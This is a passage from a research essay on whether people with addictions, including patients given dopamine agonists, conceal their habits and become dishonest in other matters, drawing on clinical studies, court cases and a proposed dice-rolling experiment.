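McGregor and Makkai found that detainees with more to lose were less truthful. Among those who tested positive, their figures imply that about 38% of people with income from full-time work failed to report a drug, compared with about 20% of the rest. People also have less to lose by admitting drug use if the police already know they use drugs, and the rate was about 17% for those arrested in the previous year, compared with 33% for those who were not.

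Some of the under-reporters may instead have been occasional users who did not think their use worth mentioning. Only 24% of the under-reporters said they had been dependent on one of the drugs in the past year, compared with 66% of those who reported accurately. If this explanation is right, denial was more common among people with a weaker drive. But the under-reporters may just as well have lied about being dependent.

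Employment was also linked to silence in a study by Earnshaw and colleagues, which Recovery Research Institute's *To disclose or not to disclose (opioid use disorder history)* summarises. The study recruited 146 patients in Delaware who were taking medication for opioid addiction and planned to tell at least one new person, often a parent, about their history or treatment. Within three months, 67% of the 124 who completed the study had told someone they planned to tell. Employed patients were 4.2 times less likely to have done so, possibly because they feared for their jobs. The 67% figure is little guide to how open active users are, because these patients already planned to disclose and had been in recovery for four years on average.

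*The impact of non-concordant self-report of substance use in clinical trials research* (Clark, Zyambo and colleagues, 2016) studied 500 participants in a trial to help people in the criminal justice system stop smoking. Many falsely denied using drugs, increasingly so as the study went on, but few falsely denied using nicotine. Nicotine is highly addictive, so craving alone does not seem to make people lie. *Comparison of Self-Reported Substance Use with Outcomes of Urine Testing* found a similar gap among African men who have sex with men. Adding laboratory tests to their own reports gave a more accurate picture of their drinking, and made a more striking difference for other substances.

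Some findings fit less well. Hilario's patients knew they would be tested every week, so a lie was unlikely to last. Someone weighing the consequences would have little reason to lie, unless lying carried no extra penalty. Shame in front of familiar staff seems a more likely explanation for their lies. *Validity of self-reported substance use* compared a research study with ordinary primary care in Iran. Among people who tested positive for opioids, 39% admitted recent use in the research study and 50% did in primary care, a difference that could be due to chance.

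Even if people's answers clearly changed with the consequences, that would not prove that they plan their lies. A man who has learned to deny his use to police officers and admit it to nurses could be doing so out of habit. A better test would change only the consequences of an admission, which experimenters can do more easily with AI models than with patients.

Doctors with addictions face some of the closest monitoring. In American physician health programmes, they typically agree to about five years of random testing, and a positive result can put their licence at risk. DuPont, McLellan and colleagues reported in 2009 on 904 doctors in 16 state programmes. About 78% had no positive test in five years. Regular use would have been hard to hide, because someone who took a drug once a week and tested positive for three days each time would have less than a 1% chance of passing ten random tests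 in a row.

Most of these doctors had therefore probably stopped using, or nearly stopped, and had little to lie about. They had also received intensive treatment and had good careers to return to. The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who weren't tested. The results suggest that consequences can influence drug use itself, but we can't infer much from them about how honest the doctors would have been if they had relapsed.

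### Whether stigma explains the secrecy

People may misreport their drug use for reasons that aren't specific to addiction. People hide many things that others condemn, including conditions that involve no craving. Many people with HIV keep their diagnosis from relatives or employers, and some deny it to researchers. The Population-based HIV Impact Assessments, a set of national surveys in Africa, test blood for HIV medicines partly because some people who say they have never been diagnosed are already taking them. Test results contradict these people's answers just as they contradict those of drug users, although people with HIV have no drive to protect. The Recovery Research Institute notes that the opioid patients' reasons for telling or not telling others resembled those of people with HIV and of sexual minorities.

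Stigma might also explain high rates of denial outside clinics and police cells. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* tested 284 people in Iran, and 32 of the 54 who tested positive had denied using drugs in the past 48 hours. The true share who denied use was probably higher, because the researchers tested almost everyone who admitted use but only about a quarter of those who denied it. But a study in one place cannot show whether the same people would have been more honest where drug use carried less stigma.

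*Prevalence and Misreporting of Illicit Drug Use* compared the drug use people reported at electronic dance music festivals with test results. In Sweden, where taking drugs is itself a crime, tests detected more use than people reported, while in Belgium they detected less. Most festival-goers are probably not addicted, so craving is unlikely to explain these differences.

Someone who holds the common picture can accept all this and still give the drive a role. A person with HIV hides one fact, but a person who keeps using a drug has to hide each new purchase and absence. The simplest way to avoid punishment would be to stop, as most of the monitored doctors apparently did. The drive helps to explain why many people instead keep using and, because of the stigma, lie about it.

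A drive could also lead to concealment without any stigma, because other people may interfere. Ruth might feel only sympathy for Daniel and still take over the bank account, so he would have a reason to hide his bets even if he were certain she would forgive him. To test this, researchers would need to find people who hide their use from someone who would help them without condemning them. Hilario's patients come close, since the staff already knew about their addiction and were there to treat it, but shame could also explain their denials.

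Legal activities offer another way to separate the two. *Diagnostic Criteria for Problematic Internet Use among U.S. University Students* (Li, O'Brien and colleagues, 2016) studied 27 students who spent more than 25 hours a week online for leisure and said it caused them problems. Seven reported lying to hide how much they were online, including one who described pretending to be writing a paper. Fear of legal trouble cannot explain those lies, though embarrassment might. But 26 of the 27 often stayed online longer than they intended, and 20 had repeatedly failed to cut back, so most of these students felt a strong pull to go online without reporting that they lied about it.

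## Whether people with addictions are honest in other matters

A drug test can show that someone lied about cocaine, but not whether they pad their expenses. Asking people is one way to learn about the rest of their conduct. In *The impact of responsible gambling framing on people with lived experience*, Marko, Thomas and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 Australians whose own gambling had harmed them. A few said they could not explain their gambling, because it did not reflect how they behaved in other areas of life.

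Remarks like these are weak evidence of honesty elsewhere. These gamblers were mostly puzzled that they had failed to stop, and one said "you're not that stupid generally", which is more about good sense than honesty. Anyone ashamed of a habit also has a reason to see it as out of character.

Other people in the same study described dishonesty that extended somewhat beyond their gambling. A 25-year-old hated being "a gambling liar and a thief". A 40-year-old said he had hidden his feelings as well as his betting, and had felt like an actor playing somebody else. The researchers also interviewed six women with a gambler in the family, who all said the gambler had lied to them about gambling. But the interviews were about gambling, so participants had little reason to mention lies about other subjects.

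### Generosity and cooperation

Researchers seem to have studied helpfulness in people with addictions much more than honesty. In *Relationship between Prosocial Behaviours and Addiction Problems*, Esparza-Reig, Martí-Vilar and colleagues (2021) found 15 studies on how addiction problems in adults relate to prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour intended to help others. Most linked addiction problems with less prosocial behaviour, but several found no link, and in one Canadian study the more helpful children were more likely to use cannabis later. Among 5,654 young Swiss men, those with gambling, video-game or alcohol problems were less prosocial than the others, while tobacco and cannabis made no difference.

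Only two of the 15 studies included people with a diagnosed addiction. In many of the others, researchers asked students about their drinking, gaming or phone use, and then about how helpful they were. The review therefore provides little evidence about someone like Daniel, who might well describe himself as helpful.

Experiments with real choices avoid some of this problem. Vonmoos, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019), in *Improvement of Emotional Empathy and Cluster B Personality Disorder Symptoms*, had 38 cocaine users and 48 people who did not use stimulants divide money between themselves and another player. The cocaine users initially gave less. The researchers tested them again a year later and used hair samples to identify 19 people whose cocaine use had clearly fallen and 19 whose use had clearly risen. Those who had cut down no longer differed significantly from the comparison group.

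The cocaine users who had cut down gave about as much as they had a year earlier, and the gap narrowed because the comparison group gave less. At the start, the cocaine users as a whole were 0.56 standard deviations below the comparison group. A year later the gap was 0.26 for those who had cut down and 0.50 for those who were using more. The researchers' statistical model, which also accounted for age, sex and symptoms of attention deficit disorder, could not predict whose giving would change. The evidence of change was stronger for emotional empathy, which rose somewhat in people who cut down and fell somewhat in people who used more.

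Another experiment found more cooperation among cocaine users. *Cocaine use disorder in females is associated with altered social decision-making* (Viola, Niederauer et al., 2019) compared 129 women in a detoxification unit in Porto Alegre, Brazil, with 55 women who had no history of drug abuse. Each played a prisoner's dilemma, in which she imagined that prosecutors were holding her and another gang member separately. If both stayed silent, each would serve one year, and if both betrayed each other, each would serve two. If only one betrayed the other, she would go free and her partner would serve three years. Betrayal shortens a player's own sentence whatever the other player does, but 66% of the patients stayed silent, compared with 33% of the other women.

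The cooperative choice in this game is to keep information from prosecutors, so the game is a poor measure of honesty. Many of the women also took the story literally. About half of the patients who stayed silent said they did not know who had committed the crime, or something similar. One in five patients had been in detention before and may have learned to be wary of informing on people, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for previous detention.

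The women also played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten chocolate wafers and both get nothing if the other refuses. The two groups made almost identical opening offers of about four wafers. The patients were more willing to accept an unfair offer of two (66% against 39%), perhaps because they preferred two wafers to none.

Generosity is also a poor measure of honesty. A player who keeps all the money in a sharing game hasn't lied, because the rules allow it. A generous person can also be a liar, as Daniel would be if he treated his friends to dinner with money he had told Ruth was gone. Generosity can even give people a reason to lie. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, people reported the results of dice rolls for money, and cheated more when cheating also benefited a charity at no cost to themselves.

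### Questionnaires about lying

Some researchers have asked people with addictions directly whether they deceive others. Sampedro and colleagues studied Spanish rehabilitation patients, who scored an average of 17.3 for manipulation on a scale from 6 to 30. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether 17.3 is unusually high.

In an earlier study, *Evaluation of self-deception* (2019), Sirvent, Herrero and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 417 people in treatment and a comparison group of 124 people from the general population. The average manipulation score was 18.4 for people treated for drug problems, 15.7 for those treated for alcohol problems and 13.0 for the general population. The average for Sampedro's patients, most of whom had mainly used alcohol or cocaine, falls between those of the two treatment groups. People in treatment also agreed more strongly that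 those who know them would say they lie and deceive to achieve their goals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 2.9 for the drug group, 2.3 for the alcohol group and 1.7 for the general population.

People in treatment describe themselves as more deceptive than other people do, but the questionnaire doesn't cover what they lie about. A man who spent ten years lying only about cocaine could truthfully agree that he often gives the most convenient answer, and that he lies to achieve his goals, if the goal is cocaine. He would get the same score as someone who lies about everything.

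Asking people to admit to dishonesty is also an odd way to measure it. Patients in rehabilitation have often talked at length about the lies they told, and many programmes treat this candour as progress. Some patients may therefore have scored high because they were more honest about themselves than other people would be. Others may have held back, since Sampedro's patients filled in their forms together in one room with the researcher present.

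### Theft and fraud

Crime is easier to define than general honesty, and it matters more to an employer. Turner and colleagues surveyed prisoners in Ontario. Of those who met at least five of the ten older criteria for problem gambling, 44% said they had committed crimes such as fraud or theft in the past year to pay for their gambling, compared with 10% of those who met one to four. The figures for lying to hide the extent of their gambling were 82% and 10%. Crime and lying were both among the ten criteria, which explains part of each gap.

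Gamblers in prison are more likely than other gamblers to have stolen, because theft can lead to prison. Turner and colleagues cite a study of patients in which 25% of pathological gamblers met the crime criterion, close to the 23% in the Barcelona clinic. If the patients' answers are accurate, about three-quarters of gamblers in treatment have not broken the law to fund their gambling.

Crime committed to fund gambling still serves the addiction, so it doesn't show that dishonesty has spread to unrelated matters, but it does show that the addiction can affect many parts of a person's life. A gambler who needs money may be tempted to steal in any job that gives access to it, so an employer can't take much comfort from the gambler having no other reason to steal.

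Some of the prisoners' answers hint at dishonesty or lawbreaking outside gambling. More than half of those who met five or more criteria denied committing any crime to fund their gambling in the year the question covered, yet all of them were in prison. A few may have stolen to gamble before that year or been unwilling to admit it, but many had probably committed crimes unrelated to gambling. Because everyone in the sample was an offender, the survey can't show whether gamblers commit more such crimes than other people do.

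### What might explain a link

If people with addictions do turn out to be less honest than average, the addiction may have made them so. Daniel lies to Ruth most weeks, and with enough practice he might find it easier to lie to his employer or his friends about other things.

The dishonesty may also have come before the addiction. People who break rules easily may be more likely to try cocaine, to gamble recklessly and to lie, in which case the addiction and the lying have a common cause. The need for money may also lead people to lie about other matters. Someone short of cash for drugs or bets can gain from lying to a lender, an insurer or an employer, and would not have that reason to lie if the habit cost nothing.

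The best evidence for traits that predate drug use comes from the same Zurich project as the study of generosity. *Stable self-serving personality traits in recreational and dependent cocaine users* (Quednow, Hulka and colleagues, 2017) measured Machiavellianism, meaning cynicism about other people and willingness to manipulate them, in 68 recreational cocaine users, 30 people dependent on cocaine and 68 people who did not use stimulants. Recreational users scored 0.43 standard deviations above the non-users, and dependent users scored 0.55 above them. The scores had almost no relation to how much cocaine people took. When 57 of the users were retested a year later, their scores were much the same, whether or not their cocaine use had changed.

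Quednow and colleagues suggest that Machiavellianism is a stable trait that makes people more likely to use stimulants. If cocaine made people manipulative, the heaviest users should have had the highest scores, and they did not. The trait also seems to be linked more to using cocaine at all than to being addicted to it, since recreational users scored nearly as high as dependent ones.

The difference may not have existed before the drug use. When the researchers first tested them, the recreational users had been taking cocaine for more than six years on average and the dependent users for more than nine, so a lasting change early in their drug use would have looked like a trait they had always had. The scores also did not predict whose cocaine use would rise or fall over the following year. The difference came mainly from cynical views of other people; the difference in manipulative tactics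 was smaller and statistically uncertain. Cynical people do not necessarily lie, and people who buy illegal drugs may have learned their cynicism from experience.

Research on gambling suggests the same. Hedrih (2022), in *New study explores the psychological mechanisms linking gambling to psychopathy*, describes a survey of 308 American students who gambled, conducted by the psychologist Matthew Kramer and colleagues. Students prone to lying, cheating and callousness were more likely to have gambling problems. They were also less likely to take precautions such as leaving before their money ran out, which may partly explain their problems. But the students were surveyed only once, so some may have become more willing to lie after their gambling became a problem.

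To find out whether a trait or an addiction came first, researchers need to start studying people before they become addicted. One of the studies that Esparza-Reig and colleagues reviewed followed 357 young Americans for five years and found that those who were more helpful as adolescents used less tobacco, cannabis and alcohol as young adults. We would expect this order if the trait came first, but the study measured helpfulness and substance use, not honesty and addiction.

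The evidence that addiction itself makes people less honest is weaker. In the one-year study by Vonmoos and colleagues, people who cut down on cocaine had fewer symptoms of a group of personality disorders that includes the antisocial, borderline and narcissistic types, while symptoms stayed about the same in people who used more. That suggests some problem behaviour rises and falls with drug use. But most of the difference came from borderline and narcissistic symptoms. Antisocial symptoms, which are probably the closest to dishonesty, contributed little. The researchers also note that another change in people's lives, such as a new relationship, could have affected both their drug use and their behaviour.

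Sampedro's patients had been addicted for between one and 48 years. Ten extra years of addiction went with less than one extra point for manipulation, after the researchers allowed for impulsivity and for patients' confidence that they could resist temptation. If addiction steadily wore down honesty, the difference should be larger. Age may hide part of the effect, because Sirvent and colleagues found that younger people score higher for manipulation, and people with long addictions are usually older. It is also possible that most of the change happens in the first year or two.

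The need for money explains theft and fraud better than it explains general dishonesty. It fits the solicitor Sedgley, who had a long record of honesty before he gambled with his clients' money. It does not explain why the recreational cocaine users in Zurich, who were not addicted and used about a gram a week, were nearly as Machiavellian as the dependent users. Earlier traits probably account for some of the wider dishonesty, and the need for money probably accounts for much of the stealing. Both can affect the same person, as when someone who was already somewhat unscrupulous runs out of money.

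### A test that nobody seems to have run

Economists and psychologists use a simple die-rolling task to measure lying about matters unrelated to drugs or gambling. In *Beyond attention*, healthy adults rolled a die under a cup 25 times and typed in the results. Half of the numbers won £1 and the others won nothing, and the participants knew the winning numbers before each roll. They were alone in the room, so they could lie without any risk of being caught.

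An honest group will report wins on about 50% of rolls. If people lie about a fifth of their losing rolls, the figure rises to 60%. One person's result proves little, because about 2% of honest people would win 18 or more of their 25 rolls by luck. But across 100 honest people, luck would rarely move the average by more than two percentage points, so a group that size that reported 60% would almost certainly include some liars.

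Ordinary people cheat a little on such tasks. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* describes two experiments in which participants could claim up to 50 cents, and honest reports would have earned them 25 cents on average. They claimed about 29 cents when reporting coin tosses and between 34 and 35 cents when reporting a die roll. People with addictions would have to cheat more than this to count as unusually dishonest.

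No published study appears to have given people with a diagnosed addiction a private dice or coin task, which is surprising because the task is cheap and takes only a few minutes. A useful study would compare people who are currently addicted, people who have been in recovery for at least a year, and people who have never been addicted but are similar in age, sex, education and debts. It should also include siblings without an addiction, who share much of the same background, and people who score high on antisocial traits but have never been addicted. The researchers should check for recent drug use, because the stimulant methylphenidate made the healthy adults in *Beyond attention* less dishonest.

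The reward should vary too. Some participants would win cash on the spot, which could pay for drugs or a bet. Others would win something of no use to the addiction, such as swapping a dull task for a pleasant one in a session of fixed length. A donation to charity would be a bad choice, given that it can encourage cheating by itself. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | When the prize is cash | When the prize is a pleasanter task | In recovery |
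|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty stays within the addiction | No more cheating than similar people without an addiction | The same | No change |
| Addiction causes wider dishonesty | More cheating | More cheating | Cheating falls |
| Earlier traits cause both | More cheating than average, but no more than people with similar traits | The same | Cheating stays high |
| The need for money extends the motive | More cheating | No extra cheating | Cheating falls once debts are paid |

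*Gender Differences in Individual Dishonesty Profiles* describes a version of the task with a virtual die that lets researchers recover each person's true rolls. They could then tell whether a higher average came from a few people who lied every time or from many who lied occasionally. If it came from a few, most people with addictions might be as honest as anyone else in matters unrelated to the addiction, despite the higher average.

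Even if a well-run experiment of this kind found less cheating among people in recovery, it would not prove that recovery made them more honest, because they may have been more honest to begin with. Researchers can train an AI model towards a narrow goal and compare it with a copy without that training, but they cannot give a person an addiction. The nearest equivalent would be to give the dice task to several thousand teenagers, follow them for 10 or 15 years, and repeat it with those who became addicted and a similar group who did not.

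## Compulsions caused by dopamine drugs

Medicines called dopamine agonists sometimes cause something close to an addiction as a side effect. They stimulate the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and in learning from rewards. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, in which the cells that make dopamine gradually die, and for restless legs syndrome, an urge to move the legs that often disturbs sleep. Some patients begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively for the first time. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

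These cases are close to a natural experiment, in which ordinary events change one thing and leave the rest mostly unchanged. The medicine appears to give a new motive to an adult whose family and colleagues have known them for decades, and the motive often goes away when the patient stops taking it. An AI developer makes a similar change on purpose when training a finished model towards a new goal. Medical records show when a patient started a dopamine agonist, whereas the Zurich cocaine users had taken cocaine for years before anyone measured their personalities. However, nobody assigned the agonists at random, and relatives usually describe the patient's old character only after something has gone badly wrong.

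### Whether the drugs are to blame

In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 Parkinson's patients at clinics in the United States and Canada and found that 13.6% had at least one impulse control disorder. Compulsive buying affected 5.7%, gambling 5.0%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5%. The overall rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest, most of whom took levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine.

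If the two groups had been otherwise alike, the agonists would account for about 10 of every 17 cases among the people who took them. But doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway. The link between agonists and the disorders remained when the researchers allowed for age. Smokers and people with a family history of gambling problems also had higher rates, so the drugs may partly bring out an existing weakness.

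Parkinson's disease itself affects the brain's dopamine system and might cause some of the compulsions. Scavone, Stelitano and colleagues (2019), in *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling*, examined 94 Italian reports of gambling that doctors or patients suspected a medicine had caused. Over half concerned one agonist, pramipexole. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the effects of the disease from those of the treatment, and noted that 1.7% to 6.1% of people with Parkinson's gamble pathologically.

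Most people with Parkinson's take dopamine medicines, so those percentages can't show whether the disease or the medicines cause the compulsions. Weintraub and colleagues later screened newly diagnosed patients who had not yet started treatment. About a fifth reported some compulsive symptoms, as did about a fifth of healthy people of similar age. The disease alone doesn't seem to raise the risk much, at least early on.

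Cases in patients without Parkinson's are even stronger evidence that the drugs cause these compulsions. The BBC's *Doctors didn't warn women of 'risky sex' drug urges* describes Claire, who took an agonist for restless legs and began exposing her chest to strangers in increasingly dangerous places, although she had a partner. She took years to connect the urges with her medicine. NICE, England's health guidance body, estimates that 6% to 17% of restless legs patients on these drugs develop impulsive behaviours. Scavone and colleagues also cite a man of 46 who began to gamble while taking an agonist for a pituitary tumour, and several people who did so while taking aripiprazole, a psychiatric drug that partly stimulates the same receptors.

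### Onset, dose and stopping the drug

The compulsion can take a long time to appear. In the published cases that Scavone and colleagues reviewed, gambling began between one and ten months after the first dose of an agonist, though in one of their own reports it began after only a week. Many of the men who contacted the BBC had taken the drugs for years, at rising doses, before their behaviour changed. In 2018, Corvol and colleagues reported on 411 French patients with Parkinson's, whom they had followed for up to five years. They estimated that 46% of those without an impulse control disorder at the start would develop one within five years, with rates of 52% for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12% for those who never had. Weintraub's 13.6% is lower partly because a single assessment misses disorders that have already passed or have yet to begin.

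Corvol and colleagues also found more compulsions among people who had taken higher doses or had taken agonists for longer. *Dopamine agonists* (2007), from the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, also described cases "especially at high doses". But restless legs patients usually take much less than Parkinson's patients, and some of them still develop compulsions, so a high dose can't be essential.

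Most patients improve when they stop the drug or take less. Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) followed up 15 Parkinson's patients more than two years after doctors had identified a disorder. Twelve had stopped their agonist or sharply reduced the dose. All 12 said they were better, and 10 no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Most were taking more levodopa than before, which suggests that the agonists were the main cause. The study was small, though, and relied on patients' own reports of behaviour that people often hide.

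Recovery can be quick or slow. Claire said her urges stopped almost immediately. Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues (2021), in *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, describe a Swiss patient whose compulsion lasted five months after he stopped taking ropinirole, a common agonist. They think repeated doses make the brain's reward system more sensitive, and that this takes months to reverse. In a few people the change may be permanent.

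The product information for pramipexole on emc, a British medicines database, recommends that doctors reduce the dose in steps, because stopping abruptly can cause a withdrawal syndrome. Health Canada's *Summary Safety Review* considered the same risk for eight dopamine agonists and found too little information to confirm it for five of them. Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010) found the syndrome in five of 26 Parkinson's patients who had reduced an agonist, with symptoms such as panic, depression and craving for the drug. All five already had an impulse control disorder. Such a patient may want to keep taking the drug as well as gambling, which gives him another reason not to tell the doctor.

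There is much less evidence on relapse. The clearest test would be to restart the drug and see whether the compulsion came back, but doctors have good reason not to try this with a patient who has just lost his savings. Scavone and colleagues had detailed records for three patients, which include one report of gambling ending after the drug was stopped and no information about what happened on restarting. The Swiss patient later lent an acquaintance 1,000 francs under pressure, a small sum by his standards, and reported no other lapse.

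### How the behaviour stays hidden

*The experiences of carers looking after people with Parkinson's disease* (McKeown, Saleem and colleagues, 2020) gives the best account of concealment. The researchers interviewed 13 people, 12 of them women, about husbands or wives whose compulsions followed dopamine treatment. Some said that when a neurologist did ask about changes in behaviour, their partner denied any. One woman kept telling the clinic that her husband was always on his laptop. When the staff asked him how often he used it, he did not tell the truth.

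Concealment took more effort once the spouses intervened. They warned local betting shops, blocked joint accounts and restricted the internet at home, and their partners often looked for secret ways round these restrictions. This looks more like planning than habit, though McKeown and colleagues do not describe the workarounds, so we can't easily judge how elaborate they were. Some spouses became secretive too. One wife hid the credit cards and checked the post for bank statements.

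Other denials look less like lies. When one woman confronted her husband about pornography with the evidence in front of them, he grew angry and accused her of making it up. Such an implausible denial was probably not carefully planned. He may have been ashamed, or he may not have thought he had a problem. Several spouses said their partners had little or no insight.

Many couples kept the secret together. Some agreed not to mention sexual changes to the neurologist because the subject embarrassed them. One wife expected that if she spoke up, her husband would lose the drug and go back to being housebound most of the time. A Parkinson's patient who admits to gambling may be giving up some of his ability to move, while Daniel would lose nothing comparable by giving up betting.

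McKeown and colleagues found most of these spouses through an online Parkinson's forum, and people with the worst experiences were probably more likely to volunteer. The spouses also had a motive to believe that the behaviour was out of character. One said that the drug had done it, not her husband, and added that this was what she'd had to tell herself. She may be right, but the spouses' accounts of what the patients were like before are not neutral.

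Doctors can miss the disorder even when nobody is trying to deceive them. The spouses said appointments dealt mostly with movement. According to Nottinghamshire APC's *parkinsons disease pramipexole info sheet*, which advises local prescribers, patients rarely recognise these changes as side effects and rarely mention them unless asked. Scavone and colleagues add that gambling can pass for an ordinary social habit. Some patients also like the change. In the BBC's *'My dad started spying on my mum'*, men said they did not want to stop the drugs because they enjoyed their stronger libido or new sexual interests, which in their cases were legal and consensual.

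The same article describes James, a retired man on ropinirole, whose daughter found a dozen recording devices and piles of notes in his loft. He had bugged his home to prove that his wife was having an affair, and had also listed the chat lines and pornography sites he used. He was organised and secretive, but much of his effort went into a false suspicion about his wife. It is also odd that he wrote down what he was hiding. His case may involve delusions as well as a compulsion, and it is a poor model for Daniel's.

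### What British patients are told

The MHRA told doctors in 2007 to warn patients about gambling and increased sex drive. Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* reports that in a 2025 audit, one in four patients on dopamine medicines still had no recorded discussion of the subject in the previous year.

In July 2025 the regulator said it had no plans to change its warnings, but it changed its mind after a long BBC investigation. Leaflets for one of the drugs called these side effects "uncommon", meaning they affect fewer than one patient in 100. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, quotes the regulator as admitting that this was an error and saying that the label would change to "common". NR Times' *Health officials to investigate potential link between Parkinson's drugs and addiction issues* (2026), published on 30 March,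 reports that the regulator is reviewing whether patients get enough information. The review covers eight agonists.

On the standard scale for medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between one in 100 and one in ten people, and a "very common" one affects more than one in ten. Weintraub's figure of 17.1% for agonist users would count as very common, but leaflets usually list gambling, shopping, overeating and sexual behaviour separately, and each of those affected fewer than one in ten patients in the study.

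### A solicitor who stole from 13 clients

Andrew Taylor ran a law practice in Cheadle, near Manchester, specialising in wills, trusts and powers of attorney, which let one person manage another's affairs. He was also treasurer of the local cricket club. According to *Cautionary tale of the £600k, six year spending spree* in Today's Wills and Probate, he took money from 13 clients aged between 67 and 100 and secretly spent it on prostitutes and adult chat lines.

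The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Solicitors Regulation Authority and Andrew John Taylor* (2016) puts the total at £624,000 between May 2011 and his arrest in July 2013. He pleaded guilty to 13 counts of fraud and received a four-year prison sentence. The published judgment does not name his illness or his medicine. But a medical report prepared for the criminal case said that he had probably shown features of an impulsive-compulsive disorder at the time, and that one of his drugs could cause compulsive and addictive behaviour. That side effect fits a dopamine agonist.

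The judge accepted that the thefts were entirely out of character for Taylor and that the drugs had very probably caused his compulsive behaviour and extravagance. The judge still gave him little credit for this, because Taylor was "competently conducting other parts of his business" and had family, friends and advisers he could have asked for help. The medical report also says that Taylor's judgement at work was unaffected apart from his handling of clients' money.

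Taylor comes closer to the familiar picture of addiction than most of the gamblers in earlier cases. Sedgley stopped reconciling his accounts and became moody at home, while Taylor apparently did the rest of his job well for two years and had no previous disciplinary record in more than 30 years as a solicitor. But the medical report relied partly on what he told the doctor, and nobody seems to have checked his other files.

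The judge's reasoning is open to question. He treated Taylor's competence in the rest of the business as a sign that he could have noticed his problem and sought help. But if a drug can create one strong motive and leave other abilities intact, a person under its influence would look just as competent, so competence is weak evidence of whether he could resist. Taylor's own lies are better evidence that he knew what he was doing. He explained his spending by telling his wife and colleagues that he had come into money, much as Stevens explained his casino winnings by claiming to trade online. He also admitted that he had known the transfers were illegal, though at first he told himself he was only borrowing.

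The tribunal called his fraud unsophisticated because he simply moved large sums from clients to himself. Suspicious activity on his personal bank account brought in the police, and his accountants would probably have found the thefts at about the same time. While it lasted, the fraud depended heavily on clients being too old or ill to check.

In January 2013 he used a client's money to pay his tax bill, because applying for a loan involved too much paperwork. The bill had nothing to do with chat lines, but he may have been short of money only because of them, in which case the need for cash had spread to his other bills. He may also have found stealing easier than borrowing once he had done it a few times, which would be spillover. One payment isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

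### One new motive or several

If an agonist added a single narrow drive, each patient should develop one compulsion and otherwise stay much the same. Many do have only one, but in Weintraub's study 3.9% of all patients had two or more disorders, over a quarter of those who had any.

Amstutz and colleagues treated three men in Bern who developed a stranger compulsion, reckless generosity. A 49-year-old man took in an asylum seeker and gave three asylum seekers more than 15,000 francs, which he could not afford. He also began binge eating, took up creative hobbies and sought sex with men for the first time. A 47-year-old taxi driver gave free rides, lent passengers thousands of francs and lost 27,000 francs on the stock market. He said he didn't want to lend the money but couldn't refuse. He had been shy but became jovial and self-confident.

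The third man, a successful businessman of 56, gave his massage therapist an estimated 2.9 million francs over four years. He felt sorry for her at first, and later kept paying partly because he hoped to get his money back, like a gambler chasing losses. He was embarrassed and hid the payments from his wife. He also borrowed from friends and took money from his company's accounts. He had no sexual interest in the therapist and almost no other compulsions.

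His motive was narrow, and his concealment looks very like a gambler's, although he was giving money away. An expensive and embarrassing commitment seems to be enough to make people start hiding things, even if their motive isn't selfish pleasure.

All three men had an elevated mood, and two met the criteria for hypomania, a milder form of mania. A person in that state may spend, give and flirt more because everything seems like a good idea. A general change in mood could therefore explain several new behaviours better than separate drives could. This explanation fits Taylor less well, because hypomania was unlikely according to his medical report, and he denied feeling elated or having racing thoughts.

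Alternatively, the drugs may weaken restraint rather than create new desires. Many spouses in the English study said their partners had become exaggerated versions of themselves, and some said that partners who had never shouted or sworn began to do both. One man told the BBC that his medicine had released homosexual feelings he had not explored before. But someone who has only lost restraint should find it hard to keep a secret, and Taylor kept his for two years. The drugs probably have both effects, in proportions that differ between patients.

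Patients don't always stay competent in other parts of their lives either. The first Bern patient lost his job after 33 years, for gross misconduct connected with risky behaviour, and his wife left him. One of the spouses in the English study had been excellent with the household accounts until her taste for exotic holidays took over, and careful bookkeeping would have got in the way of her new spending.

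### Whether the drugs change honesty itself

Dopamine drugs might make patients less honest whether or not they cause a compulsion. The lying would then be a separate side effect, and we could learn little from these patients about what a strong motive does to an honest person.

The closest experiment gives some evidence against this. *Beyond attention*, the die-rolling study of healthy adults, gave 49 people a single dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin), which raises dopamine and noradrenaline levels by slowing their reabsorption in the brain, and gave 52 others a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. The placebo group reported winning 61% of their rolls and the methylphenidate group 53.7%, where honest reports would average 50%. If nobody lied to their own disadvantage, the placebo group misreported about 22% of their losing rolls and the methylphenidate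 group about 7%.

Methylphenidate also sharpened attention and made people feel more energetic, but neither change explained the difference in cheating. The drug had no clear effect on how much people gave to charity. A third group took atomoxetine, which acts mainly on noradrenaline, and reported winning 56.7% of the time. That rate was not clearly different from either of the other groups' rates, so the experiment can't show that dopamine was responsible.

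Nobody has yet repeated the finding, and methylphenidate is not a dopamine agonist. It strengthens signals the brain is already sending, while an agonist stimulates dopamine receptors whether or not the brain has sent a signal. One dose in a healthy volunteer is also very different from months or years of treatment in someone whose dopamine cells are dying. An older study of 22 boys with attention deficit disorder even found more cheating on methylphenidate, though only among those who took it on the first day of testing.

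Other drugs that act on dopamine have mixed effects on how people treat each other. Levodopa made healthy adults less generous in some experiments. In another, which Amstutz and colleagues review, a single dose of pramipexole led women to share less with people close to them and more with strangers. This resembles the behavior of the Bern patients, who gave fortunes to acquaintances, but none of these experiments measured lying.

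A fair test would be to give restless legs patients the dice task before they start a dopamine agonist and again a year later. If the drug reduces honesty directly, cheating should rise even among patients who never develop a compulsion, but if the compulsion is responsible, cheating should rise only among patients who develop one.

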